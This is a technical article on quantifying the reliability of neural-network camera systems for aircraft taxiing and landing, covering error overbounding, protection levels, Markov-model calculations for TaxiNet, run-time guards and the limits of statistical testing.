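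The overall percentages also don't show the order in which the errors occurred. In one sequence of about 1,200 clear-noon images, with software steering the aircraft, the model's predictions were very uncertain for the first 350 or so, and some errors fell outside even its wide two-standard-deviation bounds. It predicted the errors on the remaining images accurately. Asaadi and colleagues suspect that their 600 samples included too few images like the early ones. The network had been trained on clear-noon images, so a developer who recorded only the weather and time would have had no reason to expect trouble with the early images.

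The predicted standard deviations were noticeably larger in fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 pm. Asaadi and colleagues take this as a sign of distribution shift and conclude that neither the network nor the Gaussian process can be trusted in those conditions. The model had no samples from fog, so its large standard deviation there indicates that the errors are unknown, not how large they are. For the steering loop, an engineer would also need the covariance between errors on successive images. A Gaussian process can provide this, but the study reported only the error distribution for one image at a time.

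### Errors by position, light and dirt

Broader conditions are easier to test and to write into an operating domain. He and Schumann compared two networks for the same simulated taxiing task in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. One network was good overall but had a small bias when the aircraft was left of the centreline. The other did better on the left but made substantial errors at larger offsets to the right. The aircraft taxied satisfactorily with both networks, which they attribute to the controller's robustness.

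They then varied the time of day for a network whose training images all came from 9 am. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 40 ft (12 m) of the centreline, six times the 2 m limit. The success rate was satisfactory in the morning and higher around noon. After 2 pm it dropped as the aircraft's shadow moved onto the runway in front of the camera, and the system effectively stopped working. They used this result to derive a rule that the system may operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm.

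A speck of dirt on the lens changed which of the two networks was preferable. The network that was better overall failed when the speck covered certain critical parts of the image, while the other was less sensitive to the speck's position. A developer who chose between them by average error would be assuming a clean lens.

Each run took about three minutes because the simulator worked in real time, so He and Schumann fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to choose the next run. They concentrated on conditions, such as starting offsets and headings, near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Demonstrating a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ would still take about 300,000 failure-free runs, or 625 days on one such simulator.

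### Overbounding the tails

Satellite navigation has a method for errors too rare to count. Engineers replace the measured error distribution with an overbound, a simpler distribution under which large errors are at least as likely as in reality. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, trace the first successful version to work by DeCleene in 2000. Let $F(x)$ be the true probability that the error is at most $x$, and $F_o(x)$ the same probability under the overbound. The definition requires

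$$F_o(x) \ge F(x) \ \text{ where } F(x) \le \tfrac12, \qquad F_o(x) \le F(x) \ \text{ where } F(x) > \tfrac12 .$$

The first condition covers large negative errors and the second covers large positive ones.

The definition covers the whole distribution because errors from several sources add up. *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, by Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, explains why it is not enough to check that each error rarely exceeds its own limit. Suppose two independent errors are each either +0.9 m or −0.9 m with equal probability. If each is modelled by a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the four-standard-deviation limit for each is 1 m, and neither error ever exceeds it. The corresponding limit for their sum is 1.41 m, but the sum is +1.8 m or −1.8 m half the time.

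If the errors are independent, and their true distributions and full overbounds are all symmetric with a single peak at zero, the sum of the full overbounds is an overbound for the sum of the errors. Normal overbounds are particularly convenient because their sum is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of their variances.

For the taxiing aircraft, the true offset is the estimated offset minus the estimation error. Suppose the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the steering error, which is the estimate's deviation from zero under the controller, has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the two errors are normal and independent, the true offset has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2} = 0.5$ m. The 2 m limit is then four standard deviations away, and the probability that the aircraft is outside it at one instant is $6 \times 10^{-5}$.

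Now suppose that for 1% of the time, perhaps in glare, the combined standard deviation is 1 m.

| Distribution of the offset | Probability beyond 2 m | Probability beyond 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.5 m | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 0.5 m for 99% of the time, 1 m for 1% | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Normal, widened to 0.58 m to fit at 2 m | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
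| Normal, 1 m | 4.6% | 0.3% |

The 1% of bad periods make a breach of 2 m about eight times as likely. An engineer could match this probability by widening the normal distribution to a standard deviation of 0.58 m, but the probability it gives at 3 m would still be more than 100 times too low. A normal distribution centred on zero must have a standard deviation of at least 1 m to overbound the mixture at every distance. Even the narrowest such distribution gives a probability almost 90 times too high at 2 m.

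Satellite errors present the same difficulty. Li and colleagues note that the errors typically look normally distributed near the centre, but more of them fall beyond two or three standard deviations than a normal distribution predicts. They combined a narrow-centred Cauchy distribution with normal tails, which reduced the average bound on vertical position error by 15% to 47%, depending on the data and the comparison method.

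Another remedy is to treat the bad periods separately. If the system can recognise glare, it can use 1 m in glare and 0.5 m otherwise. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to output a suitable normal overbound for each context, penalising it when it understates the errors at chosen points of the distribution. The network produced tighter bounds on satellite errors than earlier methods. However, its guarantee applies only at the chosen points unless further assumptions hold, and the method was not tested on camera errors.

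In a steering loop, the estimation and steering errors may not be independent. Suppose the true offset has a standard deviation of 0.7 m and a network always outputs 43% of the true offset. The estimate and its error then have standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m, the same as in the example, but the probability of being outside 2 m is 0.4%, nearly 70 times the figure for independent errors. An engineer who measured only those two standard deviations could not distinguish this case from the independent one.

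Splitting the permitted probability between the two errors and adding their separate limits gives a bound that holds even if the errors are not independent. For a total probability of $10^{-5}$, the bound is 3.2 m, compared with 2.2 m for independent normal errors. Liu and colleagues call this the usual workaround for prediction intervals, including those from conformal prediction, but say it is often too conservative.

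A finite test set always leaves some of the tail unobserved. Trilles and colleagues describe a method that assigns a small probability to this unknown part and assumes the worst about it. If $n$ errors add up, the method gives a finite bound only if the unknown part of each has a probability below roughly the permitted risk divided by $n$. For two errors and a permitted risk of $10^{-5}$, each unknown part must be below $5 \times 10^{-6}$. To demonstrate this directly, a developer would need about 600,000 independent samples of each error, all within the known part. According to Trilles and colleagues, engineers rarely use this method because such evidence is hard to obtain, and they often just assume that the overbound holds throughout the tail.

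### Protection levels and alert limits

During operation, a navigation system uses the overbound to calculate a distance called the protection level, which it compares with another distance, the alert limit. The European Space Agency (ESA) defines the alert limit as the largest error the system may have without issuing an alert. The true error exceeds the protection level with no more than a chosen probability, called the integrity risk. The system is available while the protection level is below the alert limit. When the protection level is above the limit, the system must signal that it is unavailable, even though the true error may be small.

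For a normal overbound with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a possible bias of up to $\mu$, the protection level is

$$PL = K\sigma + \mu,$$

where $K$ depends on the integrity risk. It is 4.4 for a risk of $10^{-5}$ and 5.2 for $2 \times 10^{-7}$. If the same rule is applied to the taxiing aircraft's offset, a standard deviation of 0.5 m and no bias give a protection level of 2.2 m for a risk of $10^{-5}$. This is above the 2 m limit, so the aircraft should not rely on the system. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.45 m would make it just acceptable, but a bias of 0.1 m would rule it out again.

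A conservative overbound reduces availability because it raises the protection level in good conditions as well as bad ones. The time allowed for an alert also matters. Trilles and colleagues cite a precision-approach standard that allows a risk of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach that an error stays beyond the protection level for more than six seconds. A taxiing aircraft can drift 2 m in little more than two seconds, so its system would need to alert much sooner.

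### A landing system that predicts its own uncertainty

To calculate a protection level from camera images, the system needs a current estimate of $\sigma$. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues at Stanford University and Airbus's Silicon Valley unit trained a network to provide this estimate. The network finds the four corners of the runway in an image and gives a standard deviation for each of the eight pixel coordinates. A separate calculation then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners.

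The network learns the standard deviations from a training penalty which, for a coordinate with error $e$, is in its standard form

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma .$$

The first term becomes large if the network predicts too small a $\sigma$, and the second if it predicts too large a one. Over many similar images, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the root mean square error. This value describes typical errors well but is not an overbound. For the mixture with 1% of bad periods, a network that could not detect those periods would learn a standard deviation of 0.51 m and understate the probability of an error beyond 2 m by a factor of six. Liu and colleagues note more generally that models trained this way need not be conservative in the tails.

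Valentin and colleagues checked whether the network was calibrated, meaning that its errors fall within the stated bounds as often as it predicts. They also checked sharpness, or how narrow the predictions are, because even a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated. On 1,261 validation images, the typical predicted standard deviation was about one pixel, and the mean error was 0.8 pixels for the version they analysed in detail. The network was well calibrated but slightly overconfident, so they suggest that a safety-critical system might increase every standard deviation by about 20%.

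A 20% error in the stated standard deviation looks small on a calibration chart but greatly changes how often large errors occur relative to the prediction. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the stated one, errors beyond four stated standard deviations are 14 times as common as predicted. Beyond 5.2 stated standard deviations, the threshold used for a risk of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, they are more than 70 times as common. Good calibration may also depend on how uniform the images are. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to an already trained network, attributes its good results on landing images to their constrained geometry and limited variation in appearance.

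**Checking the corners against each other.** A network can give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar images, so Valentin and colleagues added a check from satellite navigation, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver with more signals than it needs can test whether they agree. Similarly, the landing system has eight corner coordinates and six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. It fits the unknowns, calculates where the corners should then appear, and divides each discrepancy by its predicted standard deviation. If the sum of the squared results is too large to be explained by ordinary noise, the system rejects the image.

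In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position was consistent with both that end and the correctly located near end. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all their validation cases, the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. The check weakens as errors at different corners become more correlated, and it cannot detect a fault that shifts all the corners to match another possible aircraft position. The suggested 20% increase would also reduce the test's sum by 31%, making faults harder to detect.

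In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate how large an error could remain after an image passes the check. For each corner that could be faulty, they find the direction of error that moves the estimated position most while disturbing the fit least. They then find the largest fault in that direction that the check could miss with more than the permitted probability. The protection level is the largest position error that such a fault in any one corner would cause, plus an allowance for ordinary noise.

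They simulated an approach to a runway 50 m wide, with one pixel of noise and an integrity risk of $10^{-5}$. When the system had to estimate both position and orientation, the protection levels for sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 m. When another instrument supplied the orientation, the sideways protection level at a distance of 2 km fell to about 2.5 m. Using 30 points on the runway instead of four also reduced the protection level for distance along the approach, which at 1 km fell from over 400 m to below 26 m.

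These figures assume that the network has a $10^{-4}$ probability of badly misplacing each corner, independently of the others. Bruvik and colleagues have no measured fault rate and say that operational use would require one. With four corners, their method can cover only one faulty corner per image. At the assumed rate, two or more faults occur on about 6 images in 100 million, which is negligible. If the rate were 1 in 800, double faults would use up almost the entire integrity risk. Independence is also doubtful, because a network that misidentifies the far end of the runway misplaces two corners at once. The check detected that fault in the 2025 tests, but the four-corner protection level does not cover it.

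### Why satellite methods transfer imperfectly

Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, examine what a camera would have to achieve in a precision approach if satellite navigation failed. They allow a probability of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach for undetected dangerous errors, with $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for extreme noise and the remaining $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ for biased measurements, such as those from a landmark on the wrong runway. (The article prints $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ for the second part, but the two parts have to add up to the total.) They assume that such a bias occurs in $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ of approaches, so the monitor may miss at most one in 1,000 of these biases.

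The result depends on the assumed fault rate. If biases were ten times as common, the monitor would have to miss no more than one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate satellite fault rates from decades of operating records, but cameras have no comparable history. Thys and colleagues describe their rate as slightly more conservative than one suggested in earlier work. They add that existing models of camera errors cover only specific scenarios and do not yet meet civil aviation's requirements.

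The division between noise and faults is also less clear for a camera. Thys and colleagues count reflections and poor light as noise and a wrongly identified landmark as a fault, yet a reflection can cause the wrong identification. They also list errors in detecting features under both equipment failures, which the manufacturer must control, and environmental failures, which the monitor must catch. If a neural network misreads a wet runway, the error could belong in either category, so a developer would have to make sure that the risk budget counts it once and that somebody is responsible for it.

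A network like TaxiNet is even harder to fit into this framework. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), a review of the field, leaves out networks that go directly from image to position because their outputs are so hard to validate. The landing network outputs eight coordinates for six unknowns, but TaxiNet outputs only an offset and a heading, so it has no spare measurements to compare. To use a RAIM-style check, a developer would have to add another sensor or redesign the network to locate several known markings.

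Steering the aircraft a few metres across a taxiway can change the network's errors but hardly changes a satellite receiver's. A single overbound for the whole taxiway must therefore cover the worst position, even if the aircraft seldom reaches it. A tighter calculation needs separate error distributions for different offsets and headings, and the probability that the aircraft reaches each of them.

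## Calculating the offset probability with a Markov model

A Markov model can combine separate error rates for each position with the probability that the aircraft reaches that position. It consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray used a network's error rates to build one for a car that must stop beside a pedestrian but not beside other objects. Păsăreanu and colleagues did the same for TaxiNet in 2023. Their tables and code are public, so a reader can follow the calculation by hand from the network's errors to the probability that the aircraft reaches the edge of the taxiway.

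### From images to probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained 11,108 images with known offsets and headings from their industrial partner. On these images, the network's mean absolute error was 1.2 m for the offset and 7.9 degrees for the heading. The Markov model needs a small number of states, so they sorted both the true values and the network's estimates into bands.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same authors, gives the edges of the bands. The centre band extends 1.6 m to either side of the centreline, the near bands run from 1.6 m to 4.8 m, and the far bands run from 4.8 m to the limit of 8 m. A heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline counts as straight, and a larger angle, up to the limit of 35 degrees, counts as left or right. The five offset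 bands and three heading bands make 15 states. An aircraft that passes either limit enters an error state.

The confusion matrix then gives the number of images $C(s,\hat s)$ with true band $s$ that the network placed in band $\hat s$. Dividing each count by the total for its true band gives a probability:

$$\alpha(s,\hat s) = \frac{C(s,\hat s)}{\sum_{s'} C(s,s')} .$$

For example, the aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 images. The network classified 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, so the probabilities are 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. The model uses these probabilities in place of the camera and the network, however large the network is.

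| True heading | Images | Network reads left | Network reads straight | Network reads right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The offset table below combines the near and far bands in the network's readings, because the controller responds to them in the same way.

| True offset | Images | Network reads left | Network reads centre | Network reads right |
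|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Near left | 2,693 | 37.2% | 62.7% | 0.1% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% |
| Near right | 3,304 | 0.1% | 33.9% | 66.0% |
| Far right | 629 | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% |

The network is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest may be due to the camera's position. But it is better at recognising when the aircraft is right of the centreline than when it is left of it.

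### The controller and the aircraft

The controller in the model has three commands: turn left, go straight and turn right. It chooses one from the two readings.

| Offset reading | Heading reads left | Heading reads straight | Heading reads right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

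The aircraft's response depends on its true heading. If it is pointing straight, a turn changes its heading and moves it one band in the direction of the turn. If it is pointing right, "go straight" keeps that heading and moves it one band further right, "turn left" straightens it without changing its band, and "turn right" takes it past the heading limit. The rules for a left heading are the mirror image. An aircraft that moves outward from a far band leaves the taxiway.

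With correct readings, this controller brings the aircraft back to the centreline from all 15 states without breaching a limit. The model also has no wind or steering faults, so every breach in it begins with a misreading.

An engineer calculates the probability of a move by adding the probabilities of all the pairs of offset and heading readings that produce the command for that move. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate each pair's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its two readings.

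### The route off the right side

The aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing straight. It needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, and only one three-move route leads off the right side.

**Move 1: the controller turns the aircraft right.** This happens if the network reads the offset correctly as centre but the heading as left, so that the controller "corrects" a heading error that does not exist. It also happens if the network reads the offset as left and the heading as straight or left. The probability is

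$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266 .$$

The aircraft is now in the near right band, pointing right.

**Move 2: the controller fails to turn it back.** The correct command is "turn left". The controller instead goes straight if the network reads centre and straight, right and left, or left and right:

$$0.339 \times 0.377 + 0.660 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times 0.516 = 0.199 .$$

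The aircraft moves into the far right band, still pointing right.

**Move 3: the controller fails again.** The same misreadings now have slightly different probabilities, because the offset is different:

$$0.240 \times 0.377 + 0.760 \times 0.107 = 0.172 .$$

This time, going straight takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The probability of the whole route is $0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 = 0.0091$, or about 0.9%.

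On the left, the corresponding three probabilities are 0.121, 0.028 and 0.016. Their product is about 0.0055%, or one run in 18,000, so this route is about 160 times less likely. Most of the difference arises after the first move. Once the aircraft points left, the network identifies its heading correctly 95.7% of the time and the controller nearly always turns it back, whereas the network identifies a rightward heading correctly only 51.6% of the time.

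### Longer runs

Beyond three moves, the number of routes grows quickly because the aircraft can wait on the centreline before the first error, or recover partly and drift out again. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event in such a model, adds up the probabilities of all the routes. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a model checker called PRISM to find the probability that the aircraft ever enters an error state within a chosen number of moves. A query covering up to 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

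Carrying the hand calculation further with their published probabilities gives these results:

| Moves | Has left the taxiway | Has passed the heading limit | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| No limit | 46% | 54% | 100% |

In the first three moves, the aircraft is nearly twice as likely to pass the heading limit as to leave the taxiway. It typically passes the limit when it is pointing right but the network estimates that it is pointing left, so the controller turns it further right.

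In the model, the aircraft breaches one of the limits after 46 moves on average, and it is certain to do so eventually. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, which applies the same 15 states to a simulated robot, notes that the probability of a safety violation in an unlimited run is often one. A claim about a short run is reasonable for this system because a separate planner divides the taxi route into legs between waypoints, and the network steers along one leg at a time.

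### What overall accuracy hides

The network placed 62% of offsets and 70% of headings in the correct band. These averages depend on the mix of images in the test set. The network placed the offset in the correct band for 84% of the centre images but only 25% of the far left ones. If the test set had contained equal numbers of images from all five bands, the network's offset accuracy would have been about 50%.

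Even with the test set fixed, accuracy does not determine the system probability. A second network could have the same offset readings but mirrored heading readings, recognising right headings 95.7% of the time and left headings 51.6%. Its heading accuracy on the same images would be 69.5%, almost the same as the first network's. But the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves would rise from 0.9% to 2.3%, with nearly all of the 2.3% coming from departures on the left.

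The mirrored network is worse because both its weaknesses are on the left. It often classifies a near left offset as the centre and often fails to recognise a left heading. In the real network, good heading readings on the left make up for poor offset readings there. A developer can see this only by following the errors through the controller.

The model can also show where retraining would help most. Two of the three moves on the main route depend on the network failing to recognise a right heading, although right headings make up only 18% of the test images. Halving the probabilities of moves 2 and 3 would cut the route's probability to a quarter but raise overall heading accuracy by only a few percentage points.

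### A guard based on the network's neurons

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They could not use several standard checks, partly because they had no access to the training data, so they looked inside the network for signs of likely error.

They ran the network on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the outputs of the 160 neurons in three of its last layers. They labelled an estimate invalid if it was wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. A program then searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only with invalid estimates. One rule it found, which sets eight thresholds on seven neurons, matched 755 of the images, and the network's estimate was invalid for all of them. The network already calculates these values when it processes an image, so checking them takes little extra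 time.

They kept the rules that matched the most images and applied them to the main set. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. The accuracy on the remaining images was 66% for offsets and 76% for headings. Recalculating the main route with the new tables gives:

| Move | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller turns the aircraft right | 0.266 | 0.237 |
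| It fails to turn it back | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| It fails again | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| Whole route | 0.91% | 0.39% |

A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy cuts the probability of the route by more than half. The improvement comes mainly from the headings. With the guard, the network recognises 63% of right headings, up from 52%, and mistakes fewer than 5% of them for left headings, down from 11%. However, it recognises the near right offset slightly less often among the accepted images than among all images.

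The guard also accepts many bad estimates. The mean absolute errors on the accepted images were 1.07 m and 6.4 degrees, both above the thresholds that defined an invalid estimate. The rules were never wrong on the images used to find them, but a search through 160 neurons can find patterns that are partly coincidental, so the rules may reject some good estimates on new images.

When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it hands over to a fallback such as the pilot. If the rejections are independent, the chance of ten in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million for each move. But consecutive images show almost the same scene, so if low sun caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the second, and handovers will be far more frequent than this. The model also assumes that the aircraft stands still while the camera takes new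 images, but a real one would keep rolling.

The model applies the 17.9% rejection rate in every state, but in the published counts the guard rejected 21% of images with a straight heading and only 5% of those with a left heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

### When misreadings persist

The calculation assumes that each reading is drawn independently, with probabilities that depend only on the aircraft's current state, so a network that has misread one image is no more likely than usual to misread the next. This assumption is especially clear in Badithela and colleagues' example, where the car approaches one unchanging object and the model draws an independent classification of it at every step.

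The test images cannot justify this assumption, because a confusion matrix contains no information about the order of errors. If the cause of the failure in move 2 always persists into move 3, the probability of the route is $0.266 \times 0.199 = 5.3\%$, almost six times as high. If one lasting condition, present in 17.2% of runs, caused all three failures, the probability would be 17.2%. The published tables are also compatible with a probability of zero, which would result if the conditions that cause the first error never cause the later ones.

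Watson and colleagues provide evidence on which case is more realistic. They found that the network read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In dark images with the aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight, the network read the heading as left 621 times and got both readings right only 499 times. In bright images, the corresponding counts were 44 and 964. Darkness therefore makes the first error on the route much more common.

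Darkness also makes the later errors more common. When the aircraft was in the centre band but pointing right, the network got both readings correct in 84 dark images and mistook the heading for straight in 188. In bright images, it got both correct 258 times and made that mistake three times. A taxi that begins in the dark usually continues in the dark, so the errors on the route tend to occur together, and multiplying their average probabilities gives too low a result.

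A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. The overall heading accuracy of 70% implies that about 57% of the images were dark. Suppose that the errors on the main route occur only in the dark, that the same share of images is dark in every state, and that the light does not change during a run. Each error is then $1/0.57$ times as likely in the dark as on average. The probability of the route over all runs becomes

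$$0.57 \times \frac{0.266}{0.57} \times \frac{0.199}{0.57} \times \frac{0.172}{0.57} = 2.8\% ,$$

about three times the original figure. This still treats the readings within a dark run as independent. A worn marking or a shadow that misled the network for several seconds would raise the probability further.

### Light and dark as separate models

Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov model for each kind of light and joined them to represent changing conditions. They calculated the probability of breaching either limit in two periods of 20 steps. At least 90% of the runs had to start in the centre band, pointing straight, and the rest could start in the worst possible state.

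| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of a breach |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of pooling all the images, as the 2023 model did. This result is ten times the figure for a bright run and little more than half the figure for a dark one. A developer who saw only the pooled result would not learn that restricting the system to good light removes most of the risk.

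However, weighting the results for all-bright and all-dark runs by the share of images gives an average of about 33%, which is close to the pooled figure. Persistence has little effect on this average because a dark run of 40 steps is already more likely than not to end in a breach, and a second breach in the same run would not count. In a much safer system, few runs would have even one breach, so persistent errors could raise the average by a large factor, as they do on the three-move route.

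The separate models, like the pooled one, require the test images to represent the light in which the aircraft operates. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that researchers had not studied such perception models in visual conditions different from those used to build them.

### Reading offset and heading together

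Păsăreanu and colleagues simplified the model by treating the offset and heading readings as independent, although glare can distort both at once. They note that counting each pair of readings together would be more precise. In move 2, the controller's most common mistake requires the network to read the offset as centre and the heading as straight. The probability of this is 12.8% if the readings are independent, but it would be 33.9% if the two misreadings coincided as often as the separate tables allow. Depending on how the offset and heading readings combine, the probability of failing to turn the aircraft back in move 2 could be between zero and 45%.

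Watson and colleagues counted the pairs of readings together, and their pooled model gives a breach probability of at most 31% over 40 moves. A hand calculation from the 2023 tables, which treat the readings separately, gives about 58% over the same number of moves, even though every run starts in the centre band and pointing straight. The two models may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that treating the readings as independent can change the result by a factor of about two. Here, assuming independence raises the estimated breach probability, whereas ignoring persistence lowers the estimated probability of the three-move route.

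### What one move represents

The bands are wide compared with the errors that matter for steering. If the aircraft is 1.5 m right of the centreline and the network reports 1.5 m left, the model counts the reading as correct because both positions are in the centre band, although the error is 3 m. If the network instead reports 1.7 m right, the model counts a misreading because that position is in a different band, although the error is only 20 cm.

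The position within a band also affects the error rate. An aircraft that has just drifted out of the centre band is still close to that band's edge, where the network can easily misclassify the near right band as the centre, but the test images may be spread over the whole 3.2 m. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the 2023 method for not allowing for this mismatch between a few discrete states and a network's continuously changing behaviour. Their method uses ranges of probabilities instead of single values.

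Narrower bands would reduce the problem but leave fewer images in each. Dividing every offset and heading band into four would turn the 15 states into 240, with an average of 46 images per state, and many of the possible misreadings would never appear in the data.

Păsăreanu and colleagues do not specify how long a move takes. At 5 m/s, the speed used in other taxiing studies, an aircraft with a heading error between 11.7 and 35 degrees takes between 1.1 and 3.2 seconds to cross a 3.2 m band. With an image every 0.33 seconds, the network would make between three and ten estimates in that time. In the model, a single wrong estimate carries the aircraft across the whole band, whereas in a real control loop the controller could correct the steering after the next image. The model therefore exaggerates the effect of brief errors. It also underestimates how often errors persist.

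The 0.9% is therefore not an estimate for an operational aircraft. If it were, it would be about 900 times the $10^{-5}$ target per flight, and it covers only three moves. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error probabilities from such abstract models "with a grain of salt". The industrial partner was also more interested in the trends than in the exact values, because the system was at an early stage. The partner used the confusion matrices to retrain the network.

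## Allowing for limited data and changed conditions

In the Markov model of TaxiNet, some misreadings have a probability of zero because they never occurred in the test set. For example, the aircraft pointed left in 2,101 images, and the network did not read the heading as right in any of them. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no such misreading in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

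$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 2,101 images, the bound is 0.14%. The full offset and heading tables have 34 cells, nine of which are empty. Two of these are in the row for the far left offset, which has only 398 images, so the bound for each is 0.75%.

Even a 0.14% chance that the network reads a left heading as right can matter. Suppose the aircraft is in the near left band and pointing left, so that another left turn would take it past the heading limit. With the observed error rates, the chance that the controller makes this turn is 0.006% per move. With the 0.14% rate, it would be about 0.1%, or fifteen times as high.

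The same rule applies to tests of the whole system.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{-3}$ per taxi | 3,000 taxis |
| Below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per sign | 15,000 approaches |
| Below $10^{-5}$ per flight | 300,000 flights |
| Below $10^{-7}$ per hour | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| Below $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

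If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the sign detector needs about 23,700 approaches in total. If the developer retrains the network after the failure, the count starts again.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument about conventional software. A system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 units running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

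They also examined reliability growth models, which use the improvement from past bug fixes to predict the failure rate after the latest one. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per mission. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

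Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test. The sign detector is close to this case because it needs only 1.2 seconds of images per sign. 15,000 approaches therefore amount to five hours of images, though the approaches must still be independent.

A Bayesian calculation leads to a similar limit. Suppose an assessor initially treats all failure rates $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability density for the rate is $t e^{-\lambda t}$, and the chance of another $t$ hours without a failure is

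$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac12 .$$

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reported in 1993 that a year of perfect operation supports only an even chance of a second perfect year.

An assessor who has other evidence can do better. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for only a partial belief, such as a probability $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and assume the worst about everything else. To support a claim that the failure probability is at most $p^*$, where $p^*$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the worst case puts the rest of the belief just above $p^*$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

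$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}.$$

If the target is a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ per flight and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ needs about 83,000 failure-free flights for 95% confidence in the target. Without that prior belief, the assessor would need about 300,000. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs about 327,000, so the weaker belief doesn't reduce the number of flights required.

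The initial belief, here that the system is ten times better than its target, also needs a justification. For conventional software, this might be a simple design and a careful development process. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, consider such prior knowledge hard to obtain for machine learning, because the models are not robust and their inputs have so many dimensions.

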